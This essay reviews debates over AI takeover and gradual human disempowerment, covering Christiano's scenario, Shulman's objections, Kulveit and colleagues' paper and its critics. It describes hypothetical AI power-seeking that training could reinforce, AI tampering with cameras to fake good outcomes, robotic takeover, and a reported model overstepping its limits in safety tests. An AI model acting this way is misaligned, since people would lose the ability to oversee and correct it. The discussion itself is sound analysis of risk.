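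Christiano largely agreed. He later wrote, "I think misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in." He thought that without it, society might fail to use AI well on problems with slow feedback, such as improving government, but he called that more of a missed opportunity than a threat to humanity's survival. So the pull towards easy-to-measure goals can explain a long period of harm, but something else would have to make the harm permanent.

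The second half of *What failure looks like* describes how power-seeking could arise. A policy that sought influence for its own sake would score well in training, because doing the job well would help it get more to do. Training could therefore keep such a policy without anyone intending it. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. He found it somewhat reassuring that training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

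This is still conjecture. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures in safety tests don't settle it, since a system can overstep its limits to finish a task without seeking lasting influence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several arguments that other researchers have made for the risk on different grounds, including Cotra's claim that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI will probably lead to a loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.

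The objection also leaves out the possibility that a small group controlling obedient AI systems could refuse to share power, much as people in New Zealand resisted giving land back. Most people would then lose their say in society's direction, even though the AI was doing what its operators wanted.

### Would there be force, and how bad would it be?

The researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording made the scenario sound too peaceful. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems with the wrong goals would control military force that people couldn't overcome. As an example of the misreading, he cited a Vox article that presented the first half of the post as a scenario in which humans become irrelevant without AI seizing power.

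Christiano replied that robot armies belonged to the second half. He thought that in the first half, developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people, even with crude methods such as training them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, because the problems would involve facts too complicated for people to follow. Shulman reminded him that a system could tamper with the camera. Christiano thought developers would prevent such obvious failures for quite a long time, but he agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year.

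Shulman also doubted that a half-controlled world could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as manipulation by click-maximising feeds. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. If he is right, the slow decline that distinguishes Christiano's scenario would be only a short stage before things got better or much worse.

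People also disagree about what life would be like. Clarke lists four possibilities: slow extinction, a comfortable life without freedom or understanding, a better life than today's in which human values are only one influence among many, and a world much better than today's that uses only part of what the universe offers. One defender of the scenario imagined everybody alive leading a great life with little control over the future. When he described this to about six people interested in AI safety, they all expected daily life to be worse than it is now.

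Christiano thought AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms, but he worried about their share of influence over the long-run future. On that view, a pleasant world could still be an enormous loss, though someone who cares mainly about people alive today might consider it a success.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes several senses in which people could lose power. He finds that the most radical kinds of loss require extremely powerful AI, and he calls the case for expecting such AI speculative.

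### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed a broader version of the argument that does not depend on AI seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

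American workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Companies produce what people want largely because people earn wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, much of the money now paid in wages will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it.

Culture has always needed people to pass it on, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to die out with them. This limited how harmful a belief could become. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such a belief going without those communities. They could also test variations of it much faster, as companies already do with A/B tests for engagement.

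States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to keep enough of them on his side. Automated forces would remove this check. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states* as a partial precedent, because their governments are funded by oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens.

The paper includes Christiano's concern, that AI systems will follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, as one of its six claims. Its main addition is to explain why institutions might not correct one another. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Citizens must then rely on politics to protect their interests, with less to bargain with.

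*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could pay for a lot, but it would also make public revenue depend on AI, the dependence Kulveit and colleagues fear. Gulf governments have often bought their citizens' loyalty with public spending, so the paper describes those citizens poorly when it claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf experience suggests that a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may keep them comfortable and still give them little say.

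### Would owners keep control?

The economic part of the argument has drawn the most specific criticism. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but points out that some people will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may drive those wages down, and governments can tax what remains. People would be very unequal, but people as a whole would not lose power.

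This dispute depends on whether AI systems' wealth grows faster than people's. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth and AI systems control 1 per cent. People's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 10 per cent. After a century people are about 130 times as rich, but they own less than half of all wealth. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, as opposed to the *absolute* kind, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. If AI systems also invest people's money and earn the same return on it, people keep their 99 per cent.

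David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave Wilbin a historical reason to doubt that owners will keep up. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings similarly became figureheads. However, the aristocrats lost ground to other people, who had not been built to serve them. A critic of the comparison with kings added that monarchs gave up power partly because revolutionaries had executed some of them, which is closer to a violent takeover than to gradual decline.

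*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates these risks as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing over decisions is always bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might serve them better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, and in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he writes that he thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long. These are personal judgements, and there are no data yet to show which is right.

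The two sides disagree most about what aligned AI would do for ordinary people. Critics expect people to ask their AI advisers which forms of government would take away their power, and then avoid those. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even a perfectly loyal adviser may not be able to protect its owner. It might tell her that the government needs radical reform, but she can't bring that about alone.

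*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models part of this dispute. How well the AI has to be aligned depends on how far its capability outgrows human productivity. In the version used for calculations, imperfect alignment can be enough if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. Law can also protect people, but whether that protection lasts depends on how large a cost the law imposes on the AI relative to what the AI can produce. A $1 billion fine is half the annual output of a system that produces $2 billion a year, but only 0.05% of the output of one that produces $2 trillion.

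If AI remains a tool, the same model applies to the people who control it, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else. This is close to the critics' worry about concentrated power. But the model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and nobody knows how fast human productivity will grow alongside AI.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of this kind treat technology as if it developed by itself. They include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that slows it, such as strikes, political movements or open conflict. He borrows the historian Roland's comparison, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

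The criticism that Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to conflict is fair, although they do explain why they expect resistance to fail. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be badly directed. American states have sued OpenAI, which shows that institutions can resist. But when the company withdrew GPT-4o, the loudest protests came from users who wanted to keep it. Jedlička lists attachment among the forces that could redirect events, but in this case it worked against the corrective step.

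*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the starting point of the process, because people form their political and economic values through it. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the experiments on Facebook's and Instagram's feeds don't support such confidence.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how real use of language models can leave people less in control of their own beliefs, values and actions. It suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with independent AI. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects their members' values less well, a growing share of important work could move away from what people want, even though it is still done in a person's name. This would be an early stage of gradual disempowerment, but finding a loss of control in individual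 conversations doesn't show that it is spreading through the economy.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, proposes metrics such as AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These could be quite informative as long as no one is rewarded or penalised for the figures. But if a regulator capped the share of decisions that AI may make, a company could comply by having a manager sign each AI recommendation without reading it.
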